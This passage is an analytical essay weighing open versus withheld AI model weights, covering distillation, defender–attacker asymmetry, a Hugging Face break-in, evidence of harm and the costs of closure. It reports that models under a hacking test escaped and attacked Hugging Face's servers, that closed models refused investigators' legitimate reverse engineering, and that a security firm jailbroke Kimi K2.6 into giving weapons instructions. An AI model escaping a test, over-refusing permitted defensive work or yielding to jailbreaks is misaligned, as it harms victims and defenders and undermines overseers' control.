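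Axios reports that Z.ai withheld the weights for only two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is long enough to warn some software makers and fix urgent flaws, but far too short for the hospital in the table.

Small increases in restraint can be worthwhile even if nobody agrees to a permanent halt, because each developer that waits longer delays T. But restraint is fragile, because under a marginal-risk rule the least cautious developer sets the baseline.

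The times also depend on one another. If A publishes its weights, B and C can study them and may catch up sooner, so withholding probably slows the others as well. Distillation weakens this effect, since rivals can learn from a closed model's answers. Amodei wrote in July that it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. A lab that withholds its weights to gain time therefore has to protect its service against distillation.

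Governments could get more developers to show restraint. The Wire China describes Beijing as torn. In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and in the same speech warned about the pace of AI. Amodei thinks safety testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because its own people would be at risk too. Banning copies that already exist is much less promising. jyn, who is alarmed by GLM-5.3-Flash, still expects a ban on hosting it to fail because the file would reappear on file-sharing sites.

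### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter think withholding weights can make people less safe. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the letter, argues that open weights give defenders models comparable to the attackers' and let outside researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

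The letter compares this to open-source software, where many people can inspect and repair the code. The comparison only partly works. When maintainers fix a flaw in an open-source program, users have good reason to install the new version, but an attacker has no reason to replace an open model with a safer one.

In a reply that Anthropic published three days later, Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as he thinks the American Covid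 vaccine programme showed.

That is a prediction about future models, but the asymmetry he describes seems right because it doesn't depend on the details of AI. A software company can copy a repair to a billion machines almost for free, whereas someone has to make every dose of a vaccine and give it to a person. The letter's argument about defence is nearly all about computers, where it is stronger.

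The two sides disagree even about computer security. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Each may be right about a different kind of defender. Delangue runs a technology company that can rebuild its defences quickly, and if such companies were the only targets, open models might well favour defence.

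### The Hugging Face investigation

Delangue was speaking from experience. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its most advanced models when they broke out of the test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use a leading commercial model to work out what had happened. According to The Indian Express, the model's safeguards blocked them, so they turned to GLM-5.2. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused, and says the safeguards misclassified the investigators' reverse engineering as an attempted attack.

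This is good evidence that closed models can fail defenders when they most need help, because taking apart malicious programs, as an investigator must, looks much like writing them. Vetted access could have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, since a company can't wait for an application to be approved during a break-in. It also can't easily send another company's server a record of everything the intruder touched. The victim can run an open model on its own machines without anyone's approval.

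This case is weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and couldn't build the attacks that GLM-5.3 later could, yet it was good enough for the job. Defenders may often manage with an open model well below the frontier, at least for analysis after the fact. Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does is a different task, and Mozilla benefited from having the strongest model for it.

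The attack also came from closed models, during a test at the lab that made them. Withholding the weights did not prevent it. Any comparison with open models has to include such accidents among the risks of closed models, although publishing the weights would not have prevented this one either.

### Is there evidence of harm?

Most studies of altered open models measure what the models can do or will agree to do, and very few measure what people have done with them. SaferAI, AISI and CAISI all tested models in controlled settings, and CAISI graded the answers to its biology questions for compliance and detail but not for accuracy.

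CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi K2.6, and that the model then produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents. This does not show that the instructions would work.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is the most direct evidence so far about the model's risk, and it counts against the alarm. Lambert thinks it weakens the case for prohibiting open models.

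The absence of known attacks weakens the argument a little. If the model had let any beginner break into any company, some of the results would probably have been visible within weeks. But intruders don't announce which model they used, victims often notice a break-in late or keep quiet about it, and nobody monitors downloaded models. Six weeks is also a short time for criminals to build a new tool into their work. For biological attacks, the absence of cases is even weaker evidence, because such attacks are very rare with or without AI.

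Claims about how much harm open weights cause now rest mainly on capability tests and judgement, but better evidence could be gathered. Companies that investigate computer break-ins could record signs of which model an attacker used and publish the totals. Researchers could compare the number and quality of attacks before and after a major release, although closed models, better tools and ordinary changes in crime would make the cause hard to isolate. For biology, they could run controlled trials in which beginners work with harmless organisms, some using an altered open model and others only a search engine.

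### What does closure cost?

Withholding weights hinders independent research. AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. Studies of fine-tune-proofing are another example, since nearly all of them used downloadable models. A lab could let outsiders study closed weights, but it would then choose who examines its product. Older or weaker open models are enough for many experiments, but not for finding out how the most capable models behave.

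Withholding weights also takes control away from users. With an open model, a hospital can keep patient records on its own computers and adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. The hospital may also pay less. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

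Keeping weights closed also gives a few companies power over everyone else's security. According to Just Security, Glasswing has 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 further organisations. They are sensible choices because their software runs on billions of devices. But Anthropic chose them, and a bank in Kenya or a water company in Peru had to wait for others to find the flaws in its systems. The arrangement works only if the companies in charge choose well and remain trustworthy.

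The drawbacks of withholding weights, like the benefits, depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. While the lag is four to seven months, a researcher or hospital that can't download the best model can download one nearly as good, so a single lab's decision to withhold its weights does them little harm and protects the public for a few months. If every developer withheld its weights, both the protection and the dependence on a handful of companies could last for years. A general ban on releasing weights would therefore need much stronger evidence of danger than one lab needs to keep its newest model closed.
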